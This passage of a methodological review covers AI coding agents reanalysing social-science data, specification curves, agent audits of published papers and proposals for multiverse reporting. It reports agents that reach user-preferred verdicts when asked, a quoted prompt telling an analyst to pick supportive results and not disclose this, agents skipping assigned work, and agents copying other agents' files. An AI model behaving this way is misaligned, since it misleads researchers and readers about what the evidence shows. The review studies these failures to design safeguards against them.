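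This may explain Miao and colleagues' example of a human result with a *Z*-score of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. That m-value means that about 1.5% of the agents' analyses, or more than 60 specifications, had scores at least as negative. Such a score is hard to believe with so few countries, and it suggests that some analyses whose standard errors were too small passed review.

The 897 results also come from only 42 teams, an average of 21 each, so they aren't 897 separate decisions to report a result. Most teams in the original study submitted at least twelve models because they analysed six survey questions using both stocks and flows of immigrants. A team that planned twelve models and reported all twelve didn't select among them, but many of the twelve could still be extreme if the team calculated its standard errors in an unusual way. The 121 extreme results could therefore come from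 a handful of teams, yet the test that Miao and colleagues used to show that the m-values weren't evenly spread treats all 897 as independent.

Even with one result per team, the m-value would depend on which analyses the agents tend to choose. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) gave the immigration question to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each, and compared their statistical models with those of 20 human teams. When the prompt stated no belief, 3.8% of Claude Code's estimates were significantly positive, compared with 19.4% of the human teams'. A curve built from those runs would make an ordinary positive result from a human team look extreme. Miao and colleagues' pro-immigration agents should reduce this problem, but nobody knows what mixture of beliefs would match the analyses that competent researchers would defend.

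Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the agents and prompts. When they rebuilt the curve with Codex, the two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93 and agreed on whether *m* was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results. The 93% overstates the agreement, because most results are above 0.05 on any curve. If each curve puts 13.5% of the results below 0.05, disagreement on 7% means that about a quarter of the results below 0.05 on one curve would be above it on the other. The two agents may also share habits. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex had more analytic choices in common with each other than either had with the human teams.

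Some human methods may be missing from the curve. Miao and colleagues found that 20% of the human results came from types of model that the agents had not used. Even two models of the same type can differ in countries, controls and measures. In an earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh and colleagues list 32 choices that human teams made and neither of their agents did, including some Eastern European countries and a family of methods for combining survey questions into one score. An analysis that makes one of these choices may get an extreme score just because the agents never tried it.

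Finally, the best analysis may be rare. In a grid like Del Giudice and Gangestad's, but with six two-way choices instead of five, only one of the 64 specifications has all six choices right. If the others are biased towards zero, the right one gives the largest estimate, and its m-value is 2/64, or 0.03. A researcher who chose it for good reasons before seeing any data would look like a cherry-picker. The agents' curve contains every model they tried that passed review, but a careful researcher reports only the models they consider best, which aren't a random draw from a curve like that.

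The m-value can also miss cherry-picking. The range from −5.3 to 2.9 includes significant results in both directions. Someone could report a *Z*-score of −4 to argue that immigration undermines the welfare state, or 2.5 to argue the opposite, and either result would have an m-value above 0.05.

### The same estimates, a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues found that the verdict can change even when the estimates hardly do. They distinguish the *design layer* of an analysis, which contains the analytic choices, from the *verdict layer*, where the analyst draws a conclusion from the estimates. Breznau and colleagues had already found that, among human teams, the share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded.

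In one experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents changed some of their analytic choices, but the average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 for both Claude Code and Codex. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. These increases could easily be due to chance.

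Differences between the two experiments could explain why this result seems to contradict that of Miao and colleagues. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief at the start, while Miao and colleagues repeated the reminder in every round. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all the statistical models in a run, so their figure can't show whether an agent would have picked a convenient one as its main finding. They compared agents with one belief to agents with none, which should give a smaller gap than comparing two opposite beliefs. The two studies also used different language models.

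In another experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues openly asked for confirmation, as Bertran and colleagues had done. They told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts changed completely, while its estimates changed little:

| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly negative | Runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
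| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, asked for confirmation | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, asked for confirmation | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Neither a specification curve of Claude Code's estimates nor their m-values would reveal much of the difference between the two prompts. To see it, a reader has to compare the written conclusion with the estimates behind it. In one run, for example, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported because 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the expected direction. That is weak evidence because all 18 come from the same surveys, so they can agree by chance, just as all 90 résumé estimates can.

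One protection is to state in advance what pattern of results would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to plans that left out such a rule. The number of plans without one rose from 9 of 20 under the neutral prompt to 12 of 20, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. But this is probably only part of the explanation, because their counts also show that at least 6 of the 8 runs that did state a rule ended in support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. An agent that knows which verdict the user wants can also write a rule that is easy to satisfy, so the rule has to be written by someone else or before the request is made.

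## AI agents check published papers in management and finance

The curve for immigration came from agents that analysed the data as they liked, so it contained only the analyses they chose. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, also began by letting agents choose freely, but found that they mostly made the same few choices. They then designed a procedure in which one agent lists the analytic choices behind a published paper, and other agents rate the options, run the analyses and check the work. They used it on ten papers from a management journal and, in a second study, on 324 finance papers.

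### What 150 agents disagreed about

They modelled their pilot on an experiment by Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in which 164 teams of human finance researchers tested the same six hypotheses on the same trading data. Standard errors describe how much estimates vary from sample to sample. *Nonstandard Errors*, the paper reporting the experiment, calls the variation between teams using the same sample a *nonstandard error*. This variation was about as large as the standard errors, and the teams underestimated it.

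Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trades and quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Each agent chose how to measure six features of the market and estimated how much each had changed per year. The whole pilot cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human version had taken 343 researchers and roughly 27 person-years. The interquartile range in this table is the width of the middle half of the agents' estimates, in percentage points per year:

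| Feature | Median change per year | Interquartile range | Most influential choice | Variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or levels | 88% |
| Realized spread | +4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | +3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or levels | 21% |
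| Price impact | −10.31% | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

Trading volume is the only outcome for which a single choice, whether to count dollars or shares, explains 95% of the variance in the estimates. Agents that counted dollars found that volume grew by about 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Both groups were right, but they had chosen different estimands. The price of a share rose, so fewer shares could change hands for more money. Among agents that chose the same measure, the interquartile range was at most 0.25. For market efficiency and the realized spread, no single choice explains even a fifth of the variance.

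The amount of disagreement also depended on which models took part. Of the agents running Claude Sonnet, 87% used autocorrelation to measure market efficiency, while every agent running Claude Opus used variance ratios. When 35 agents running OpenAI's models did the same task, 34 counted volume in shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line. None used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had used, although the wording of the instructions may have led the agents to avoid it.

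Two AI reviewers then criticised each report, and the agents revised their work. Many made real changes, with 42% of them switching to a different measure, yet the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Peer review had reduced disagreement among the human teams.

Finally, the agents read the five reports with the highest ratings and revised again. Among agents using the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but mostly because they copied. Of the agents that had measured efficiency by autocorrelation, 71% switched to the variance ratio used in the top reports. For volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. A good argument for either measure should have moved them in one direction. Agreement among agents that have seen each other's work is therefore poor evidence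 that they are right. In trial runs without strict isolation, some agents found other agents' files and copied them.

### Dividing the work

The procedure for checking a published paper replaces the crowd with a few agents that have different jobs:

1. An agent records the paper's main claim and where the estimate appears, and a person checks the record. Another agent reproduces the estimate from the authors' data and code. If it can't, the audit stops.
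2. An agent lists every analytic choice and every plausible option, including options it suspects are wrong. The management papers had between 138 and 266 options each.
3. A different agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, using the conditions that Simonsohn and colleagues set for a specification curve. It selects the four to eight choices that seem to matter most, builds a grid of 100 to 250 specifications from them, and decides how to calculate the p-values. Nobody has run an alternative specification yet.
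4. Another agent writes the code and runs the grid.
5. A reviewing agent checks the code, recomputes three specifications itself, and sends serious errors back.
6. An agent looks up what the authors wrote about the choices that matter most, and reruns any check they describe. The last agent writes the report with a script that takes every number from the results.

An agent that lists options without also rating them has no reason to leave out one that would be awkward to defend. Rating the options before any results exist keeps the rater from rejecting a specification because of its estimate. The agents in the immigration experiment had no such protection, and one raised a reasonable objection to a regression only after seeing an unwelcome result. Fixing the method for p-values in advance matters for the same reason, since the choice of standard error can determine whether an estimate is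 significant.

The agent that runs the grid must follow the list and record any failure instead of substituting something easier. A reviewer checks the work because agents don't always do this. Across the ten management papers, reviewers found five errors serious enough to invalidate results and about 40 other major ones. Some errors would have produced plausible numbers. For example, one agent labelled an invalid shuffling procedure a randomisation test, and another let the real effect leak into a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none.

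For the finance papers, agents usually had to rebuild the data themselves, so Gao and Xiao added more rules. Agents that rebuild the data are not allowed to estimate the treatment's effect, which keeps them from adjusting the sample until the effect appears. If the reproduction doesn't match the published figure, an auditor must write down each suspected error before finding out how correcting it would change the estimate. No agent may read other people's critiques of the paper.

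These rules control what each agent knows when it makes a decision, but they don't make the agents independent. In the management study, the agent that listed the options and the agent that rated them both ran on Claude Opus 5, so both may miss an option that this model tends to overlook. The agents can also change a test after running it. For one of the ten papers, they tested the whole curve by pretending that the policy had changed on other dates. The reviewer noticed that many of these comparisons overlapped with the real date, so the agents moved them further away, which lowered the joint p-value from 0.09 to 0.035. The reason for the change was sound, but under this procedure the code has already run by the time a reviewer sees it. A suspicious reader could therefore question whether the first result influenced the change, and could raise the same doubt about many choices in the published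 papers.

### Ten management papers

The journal's archive holds more than 400 sets of data and code. Gao and Xiao chose three papers while they were building the procedure, drew five at random from one year, and picked two for their subject. They call the papers A to J to protect the authors. For each one they report the *survival rate*, the share of specifications that give the published sign and a p-value below 0.05. It measures how fragile a result is, whereas the m-value measures how extreme it is. The last column gives the survival rate when a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out the whole audit again:

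| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Survival rate | Survival rate, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | Not reported |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | Not run |
| F, second analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | Not comparable |
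| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 0% |

The highest survival rate in Gao and Xiao's table is 78%, although they write that survival ranges "from unanimous to zero". Only the sign of the result is unanimous, and only in Paper A and the main analysis of Paper F.

Most of the low survival rates come from estimates losing significance rather than changing sign. Paper C studies a treatment that covered whole areas but calculates standard errors as though smaller units had received the treatment separately. As with the immigration surveys, ignoring the grouping can make standard errors much too small. When the agents calculated standard errors by area, the p-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. The median estimate across the grid was still about 1.2 times the published one, but the data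 can't rule out chance.

Paper E has a more serious problem, because 78% of its specifications have the opposite sign. It compared places that had just received the treatment with places that had received it earlier. Suppose one factory fits machine guards in 2021 and another in 2023, and the benefit takes several years to build up. In 2023, incidents fall by 5 at the second factory because of its new guards, and by 8 at the first because the benefit is still growing. An analyst who uses the first factory as the baseline will conclude that guards cause 3 extra incidents. The agents traced all of Paper E's published effect to such comparisons, and the effect disappeared when they left them out.

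A high survival rate can also mislead. In Paper J, 91 of the 192 specifications survive, the third-highest rate in the table. But in 90 of those 91, the treatment also seems to have an effect before it happens, so most of the specifications probably contain the same error.

The second model reached the same overall verdict as the first on six of the ten papers. The two models calculated p-values differently for Papers A, D and H. For Paper H, the first model redrew the random assignment and found no significant specifications, while the second used a bootstrap and found that 38% remained significant. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, rated none of the listed methods as giving a trustworthy p-value for Paper A or Paper D. On Paper I, the second model left out a control for trends that the first had included in every specification.

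So the survival rate is itself sensitive to how p-values are computed. Fixing one method in advance stops an agent from choosing a method based on its results, but it also hides how much the survival rate depends on that choice. A grid that included every defensible method would show this directly.

### Assurances that did not hold

Authors often tell readers that a particular choice makes no difference. In five of the ten papers, a statement about robustness or about a diagnostic check did not hold when the agents tested it on the paper's own data:

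- One paper's authors wrote that calculating standard errors at the level of the treatment did not change the results, but every main specification lost significance.
- The authors of Paper E wrote that the results were similar without some of the treated groups. Without those groups, the estimate fell to about zero.
- The authors of Paper A made a claim about the definition of the outcome. With the published definition, 58% of the distinct specifications were significant, compared with 2% under the alternative.
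- One paper described a standard diagnostic of its method as harmless, and the output of the authors' own code contradicted it.
- One paper's table of diagnostics did not match the sample that its main procedure produced. The correct figures were much less favourable.

These cases come closer to evidence of selection than a low survival rate does, because they concern what the authors told readers. Two other findings concern how the work was done. In one paper, the published way of constructing the sample was the only one of several that gave a p-value below 0.05. The published version of another paper omitted a test that had appeared in an earlier public version, and when the agents reproduced that test, they found no effect. But a referee may have asked for the test to be removed, or an author may have run it on an older version of the data. Gao and Xiao say that such patterns do not establish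 selective reporting or intent. They also found that when authors gave reasons for an important choice, the audit often supported those reasons.

### 324 finance papers

Ten papers, only half of them chosen at random, can't show how common any of this is. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) applied a similar procedure to papers that reuse 13 *natural experiments*, events or rule changes that affect some firms and not others. From 2005 to 2007, for example, American regulators lifted certain limits on short selling (betting that a price will fall) for every third stock in a large index. At least 87 papers have used this event to study outcomes ranging from share prices to corporate investment, which gives false positives many chances to arise.

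The agents checked one main claim per paper. Of the 324 claims, 306 are that the event raised or lowered something. The median paper involved 26 analytic choices with 215 options. The median grid had 192 specifications, and the agents ran 62,409 specifications in total. A specification *supports* a claim if its estimate has the published sign and a p-value below 0.10, which is more lenient than the threshold for the management papers.

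The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates (128 of 305). To count as reproduced, an estimate had to be significant, have the right sign and fall within about 25% of the published one. The low rate mostly reflects how hard it is to rebuild a dataset from its description. The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers. With these, they reproduced 15 of 18 claims, compared with 39% of the rest. In 87% of the failures where they could compare sample sizes, theirs differed from the published one by more than 1%.

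On average, 25% of a claim's specifications supported it, and 68% had the published sign. For 23% of the claims, no specification supported the claim. If the events had no effects and nobody had selected results, the two averages would be about 5% and 50%. The actual averages are higher, but a fluke in the data could also raise support, since the agents used much the same data as the original papers.

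For 50 of the 306 claims (16%), the result depended on a single choice, meaning that at least half of the specifications supported the claim under one option and at most 10% did under another. This almost never happened when Gao and Xiao shuffled the option labels at random. In one paper about a state law, the result depended on which of three modern methods the analyst used to avoid the problem in Paper E. Support was 100% with one method, 81% with another and 2% with the third, though the auditor had accepted all three.

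The definition of the outcome was most often the decisive choice. It changed support by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for the time period and 8 for the comparison group. The choice of control variables, a common subject of robustness checks, changed it by 11.

### Why support falls away from the published specification

Gao and Xiao also counted how many choices each specification changed from the paper's own:

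| Choices changed | None | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced claims (114) | 81% | 64% | 57% | 47% |
| Claims not reproduced (152) | 14% | 15% | 15% | 14% |
| All claims with an identifiable specification (267) | 43% | 36% | 34% | 28% |

The steep fall from 81% to 47% covers only the 114 reproduced claims. Part of the initial fall, from 81% to 64%, is automatic, because a claim counts as reproduced only if the paper's own specification gives a significant result. The starting figure is below 100% mainly because the auditor often chose a stricter method for p-values than the paper used. The further fall from 64% to 47% is more informative.

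Authors who tried several specifications and published a favourable one would be expected to produce this pattern, but honest authors could produce it too. If a hundred researchers each fix one specification in advance and journals publish only the significant results, the published specifications will tend to be favourable. Support will fall as one moves away from them, although no researcher chose a specification for its result.

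Claims about the most heavily used events are no less robust than other claims (p = 0.90). They should be less robust if repeated use of the same events had encouraged fishing for significant results. Within each event, later papers and papers by authors who repeatedly use these events are slightly less robust. These associations are weak evidence because Gao and Xiao tested 15 characteristics against four measures of robustness, which gives 60 chances for a low p-value. Among the 201 papers from an existing database, both associations were close to zero or insignificant once the regression included all the characteristics.

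Another explanation is that the authors knew more than the auditor. Someone who has worked on a law for years may choose the right sample and outcome, so that each change makes the analysis worse. The auditor tried to remove bad options, and using only those it rated valid barely changed average support (23% instead of 24%). But the auditor may lack the authors' knowledge, and in 259 papers it excluded at least one of the authors' own options. Restoring those options raised average support from 23% to 26%. Support was 28% among the specifications that used the authors' own option for every restored choice. Good judgement and selection could explain this pattern equally well.

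The authors' explanations of their choices give only modest support to the idea that they used better judgement. For each paper, an agent picked the four to six choices that most threatened the claim and looked up what the authors said about them. The authors said nothing about 42% of these choices and defended 7% with a reason or a check. For another 18%, they made a claim that did not hold when the agent tested it. However, the agent picked the choices after seeing which ones hurt the claim, and it usually tested the authors' statements on rebuilt data. Authors also have limited space and may leave out reasons that their readers already know.

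The agents had to substitute at least one data source for 77 papers, but this explains little of the low support, because claims from those papers had average support of 24%, compared with 25% for the others. Faulty reconstruction probably explains much more. Among the claims that the agents could not reproduce, the authors' own specification did no better than any other, with support at about 14%. Either the agents were analysing different data from the authors, or the published estimate was wrong, and readers can't tell which from the grid. The average of 25% combines these cases with the reproduced claims, which averaged 41%.

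The agents also made mistakes. The first round of code reviews found critical errors in their work on 49 papers, which the agents fixed. At the end, 108 serious findings remained in 69 papers, but only 14 of those findings could change an estimate. Running each paper through the procedure only once leaves a larger uncertainty. In the management study, a second model disagreed on four papers out of ten.

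Finally, many of the studies may have had too little data. In 43% of specifications, the estimate had the published sign but was not significant. A published estimate that is twice its standard error loses significance at the 0.10 level if the standard error grows by 22%, even if the estimate stays the same. For an estimate five times its standard error, the standard error would have to triple. Claims with stronger published results held up much better, as we would expect if too little data were the problem. But larger standard errors alone cannot reverse an estimate's sign, and in 32% of specifications the sign was the opposite of the published one.

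Faulty reconstruction and weak data could therefore explain much of the low average. They account for less of the fall from 64% to 47%, for which selection and good judgement both remain plausible explanations. Data from later years or other countries could help separate the two, because the authors' estimates should hold up if their specifications were better and shrink if someone chose those specifications for their results.

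### Human reanalysts

People have checked published papers on a similar scale, but took much longer. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 articles from journals that require authors to share their data and code. According to Gao and Xiao, the teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article. Auditing a management paper took about three hours of agent time and cost between $28 and $96, with a median of $56. The finance papers took longer, with a median of 22 hours in a sample of ten runs, because the agents had to rebuild the data.

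The human teams found much better results. Besides the 72% of significant estimates that held up, more than 85% of the published claims were reproducible. The gap between 85% and the 42% in finance is weak evidence of a difference between the two literatures, because the human teams had the authors' files. With authors' materials, the agents reached 83%.

Much of the gap between 72% and 25% also disappears in a fairer comparison. Most specifications in a full grid change three or more choices at once, so they differ more from the original analysis than human reanalyses usually do. When only one choice was changed, support for the reproduced finance claims was 64%. The human teams' verdicts also varied with experience, as the agents' verdicts varied with the model, and more experienced teams found lower robustness.

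People also look for problems that a grid can miss. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, printed in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024), reported coding errors in about 25% of the articles, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages. If such an error is in the data that the authors share, it may affect every specification in the grid.

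In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalysed each of 100 claims, one per study, choosing their own methods. Only 34% of their estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.2, but 74% of the reanalyses led to the same conclusion as the original. Each analyst submitted the analysis they thought best, whereas a grid gives every combination of acceptable options the same weight. If people mostly avoid odd combinations, their results will look more robust than a grid's, even for the same paper.

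Neither method shows whether a finding would appear again in a new sample. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) collected new evidence on 274 claims from 164 papers, nearly always with enough data to detect the original effect. Of those claims, 55% replicated. The study covered a different set of papers, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

Nobody yet knows how often an audit by agents would raise a false alarm. Gao and Xiao propose testing the procedure on findings already known to be robust, on null results, and on studies with deliberately planted weaknesses. Until someone does that, an editor who sees a survival rate of 10% can't tell how often a sound paper would score that low.

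## Proposals to require multiverse reports with AI-generated analyses

An audit like Gao and Xiao's comes after publication, but researchers could include a multiverse analysis in the paper itself. Bertran and colleagues propose that every AI-generated analysis come with a specification curve or something similar, and that researchers disclose the exact prompts, as many already do with code and data. Their main worry is the abundance of AI analyses rather than errors in them, because a user can collect many defensible ones and publish the most convenient.

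The proposals name no journal, funder, AI laboratory or regulator that has adopted the rule. Someone may still require such reports as of December 2026, but for now the idea is best treated as a proposal.

The instructions they wrote for their own AI analysts are a good argument for disclosing prompts. When they wanted support for a hypothesis, they told the analyst to prefer one-sided tests, to present the most supportive defensible specification as its main result, and to add "a concise set of supportive sensitivity checks". The version that openly encouraged p-hacking also included the line "Do not mention this anywhere in your report." An analyst that followed these instructions would report a result along with several robustness checks that all supported it, and readers would need to see the prompt to learn that the checks had been chosen for that reason.

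The last prompt alone may not reveal much, because a user can encourage an agent gradually over a long conversation. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, want researchers to preregister their prompts and record how they arrived at them, including later changes. They call rewording a prompt until it gives the expected answer "PARKing", after HARKing. They would prefer researchers to avoid language models for most data analysis, partly because the same prompt can give different answers on different days. That objection is strongest when a model reads the data and answers directly. If an agent writes code, anyone can rerun the code, though the agent may write different code if run again.

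### What the rule would have to settle

Short and colleagues describe three usual ways to draw up the grid of analysis options, which are reviewing the literature, consulting experts, and asking independent analysts for the one analysis each prefers. A literature review can inherit publication bias, and experts can list only the options they know. AI agents could draw up the list with little effort, but they may tend toward similar choices and omit the same options. It would be safer for one party to list the options and another to rate them, as in Gao and Xiao's audits.

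What belongs in the grid also depends on the report's purpose. If researchers want to know why a field keeps getting contradictory results, they should include every method in common use there. If they want to test one claim, Short and colleagues' reasoning favours including only methods that are interchangeable for testing it. A reporting rule for AI-generated analyses would mostly concern single claims, so it would usually need the narrower grid.

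The grid of specifications has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, or its designer can drop the specifications that give unwelcome ones. Short and colleagues advise researchers to preregister the grid and the reasoning behind it, including the combinations they ruled out. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, prefer a *registered report*, where a journal has experts review the plan before the analysis begins, so that they can remove poor or redundant specifications. Neither arrangement works well if the data are already public, as with the surveys of teenagers, because an AI agent can explore them in minutes before the plan is registered.

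The rule would also have to cover abandoned and failed runs. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study of friendships in 34 school classrooms and found that only 3 to 12 of the classroom models were usable, depending on the specification. Researchers often change settings until a model works and rarely report the attempts that didn't. If the failures are related to the result, leaving them out can bias the specification curve.

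Users can easily edit a log they keep themselves. The company that runs the AI model could keep a more reliable one, but this would raise privacy problems. Users could also still do the exploratory runs with another company's model or on their own computer.

### When AI labels the data

When researchers use AI to turn text into data, their choices of model and prompt are analytic choices too. Suppose the factory uses a language model to label each incident report as serious or minor. If the night shift writes shorter reports, and the model tends to label short reports as minor, nights will look safer than they are. Another model might not make this mistake, so the comparison between shifts could depend on which model the factory used.

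Linde and colleagues examined this problem in a study of German politicians. The original researchers had labelled sentences for signs of *communion*, roughly warmth and concern for others, and found more of it among politicians from left-leaning parties. They had chosen the model DeepSeek-V3 because it agreed best with human labels on a test set. Linde and colleagues varied the labelling as well as the later analysis:

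| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling with a language model | 4 models × 2 system prompts × 3 forms of the prompt × 2 definitions of a signal | 48 |
| Labelling with a trained classifier | 28 set-ups × 2 kinds of training data × 2 definitions of a signal | 112 |
| Sample of sentences | 15,000 at random, 5,000 at random, or 300 per party | 3 |
| Statistical model | Simple regression on party averages, or a model of individual sentences | 2 |

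There are 48 + 112 = 160 ways to label the sentences, which makes 160 × 3 × 2 = 960 specifications. The two statistical models estimate different quantities, so Linde and colleagues put their results on separate curves.

Most estimates had the same sign as the original result, but their size depended partly on the labelling. Two of the language models, Gemma3 and LLaMA3, gave much lower estimates than the other methods. A third, Teuken, left more than half of the sentences unlabelled in every set-up. These failures were spread unevenly across the parties, so they could create or hide a difference between left and right.

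Linde and colleagues argue against simply using the most accurate model, because accuracy on a test set doesn't show whose sentences a model gets wrong. A model that gets 10% of sentences wrong at random may distort the comparison less than one that gets 5% wrong, if nearly all of those errors are about one party.

They left DeepSeek-V3, the model used in the published analysis, out of their grid because they regard models that researchers cannot run on their own computers as fundamentally irreproducible. A reporting rule would therefore need to make authors either run at least one model that others can keep and rerun, or publish the labels.

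### What it would cost

Computing costs are a weak objection to most such reports. The sixty agents that analysed the immigration question cost roughly $1.70 each, and Gao and Xiao's audits of management papers cost less than $100 each.

Adding another regression takes almost no time, but each new model or prompt has to label all the text again, which can take much more computation. Running 48 language-model set-ups on 15,000 sentences, for example, requires 720,000 labels. Linde and colleagues therefore recommend a small, preregistered grid of the most important choices.

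People's time is harder to save. Bertran and colleagues concede that people can't feasibly review every defensible analysis, and therefore rely on automated auditing.

### Padding the grid

Suppose that 4 of 10 specifications support a claim. Here is what happens to that share when somebody enlarges the grid to 40:

| Grid | Specifications that support the claim | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 10 | 40% |
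| Add 30 near-duplicates of the supporting ones | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Add 30 weak specifications that don't support it | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Make four trivial variants of all ten | 16 of 40 | 40% |

An author can use the first kind of padding to make a fragile result look robust. Linde and colleagues imagine someone who averages a billion numbers a million times, each time leaving out a different number close to the average. All million specifications will agree, but none of them tests the choices that matter. A critic can instead add weak specifications to make a sound result look fragile. Linde and colleagues agree with Auspurg that the billions of regressions about the welfare state have this problem.

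The share stays at 40% when authors add trivial variants of all ten specifications, so a partial remedy may be to require them to combine every option with every other and give a reason for each combination they leave out. They then can't add trivial variants only to the specifications they like.

But they can still list one option several times. Suppose a claim holds with measure A and fails with measure B, so that half the specifications support it. If the author includes nine slightly different versions of A, the share rises to 90%, even if the analysis runs every combination of the listed options. Readers could correct for this by grouping the versions of A together and giving A and B equal weight. Short and colleagues also recommend measuring and reporting how similar the datasets behind the specifications are. Both approaches require someone to decide how similar is too similar, and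 that decision can also bias the result.

The joint test for specification curves accounts for the similarity of duplicated specifications, but not for the author choosing which ones to duplicate based on their results. If the author duplicated four specifications because they were significant, the test mostly repeats those four analyses, and a fluke that made them significant will probably make the whole curve significant too.

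### Withholding the report, or shopping in it

When multiverse reports are optional, an author who dislikes the results can leave the report out. Probably the strongest argument for requiring reports is that a missing one would be obvious. An author could still run several grids of specifications in private and submit the most favourable. Preregistering the grid makes that harder, as long as the registry shows every plan the author filed.

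An author can also search the multiverse for the specification with the most striking result, think of a reason for it, and present it as the main analysis. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) mentions the danger that AI will generate many results from which researchers pick the one they want. To prevent this, the rule could require authors to name their main specification before running the others, or to report p-values adjusted for the search, as PIMA does. Neither remedy covers an earlier search that the author didn't disclose.

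These remedies work best against people who have something to lose if somebody checks their work. A journal can compare a paper with its registered plan, but nobody does that for a chart in a company presentation.

### Showing users the paths an agent did not take

Even an honest report is useful only if it changes what readers believe. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics but not enough to build a multiverse themselves. The experiment used an *agentic path map*, which shows the user the alternatives an AI agent could have chosen, after the agent has finished. This map was a specification curve with explanations of each choice.

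Each participant considered two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win a fight. The researchers had nine defensible analyses of each, with estimates on both sides of zero. For one question, the participant saw a single analysis, always the lowest or the highest of the nine. For the other, they saw either all nine or just the lowest, median and highest. Participants stated what they believed before and after, and the researchers measured how far they had moved:

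weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief).

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the displayed result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Participants gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight when they saw several analyses (interval 0.15 to 0.41), and their final beliefs were closer to the median of the nine. They also spent over two minutes longer on the results. On a nine-point scale, they rated the material about 0.7 points harder and its presentation about 0.4 points more demanding. About two-thirds preferred the map.

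The design probably exaggerates the benefit, because the single analysis was always extreme. A user whose agent chose a typical analysis would gain less from seeing the others. Moving towards the median is also an improvement only if the nine analyses are about equally good. If the map were padded with analyses that support one result, the same tendency would draw people towards that result.

Asking users to think of alternative analyses themselves seems much less promising. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 users named a specific control variable or statistical model. Seeing nine analyses instead of three made little clear difference, so three may be enough, but whoever picks them would then have a great deal of influence.

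### The most frequent result is not the likeliest

Participants who saw conflicting analyses moved towards the middle but became barely less certain. Seeing several analyses widened the range of answers they marked as plausible by only about 2% of the scale, and the interval around that estimate included no change. Some said the disagreement had made them less sure, while others settled on the median or looked for the one correct analysis.

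Choosing the most common or most central result can give a false impression of probability. Four of the factory's seven start years (57%) show a fall in incidents, but that doesn't mean there is a 57% chance that the factory became safer. The percentage depends on which start years are listed, and adding two more would change it without changing anything at the factory.

Short and colleagues distinguish the margin of error within one analysis, to which statisticians can attach probabilities, from the spread across analyses, which shows only which results are possible under defensible choices. An m-value gives the chance that a randomly drawn analysis would produce such a result, not the chance that the result is true.

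A multiverse report that begins "85% of specifications support the claim" makes this mistake more likely. It would be better to begin with the analytic choice that separates the supporting results from the others. Readers who know that the claim holds with measure A but fails with measure B can ask which measure is better.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, think that reports across many specifications are an inadequate protection, since researchers can choose which checks to run and report. They propose a different safeguard for studies in which a language model produces the data:

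1. The researcher develops the prompts and settings on existing models.
2. The researcher preregisters them, along with the analysis and precise rules for which future models will qualify.
3. The researcher waits for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

The text may already exist, but the model that will label it doesn't, so nobody can adjust a prompt to suit it.

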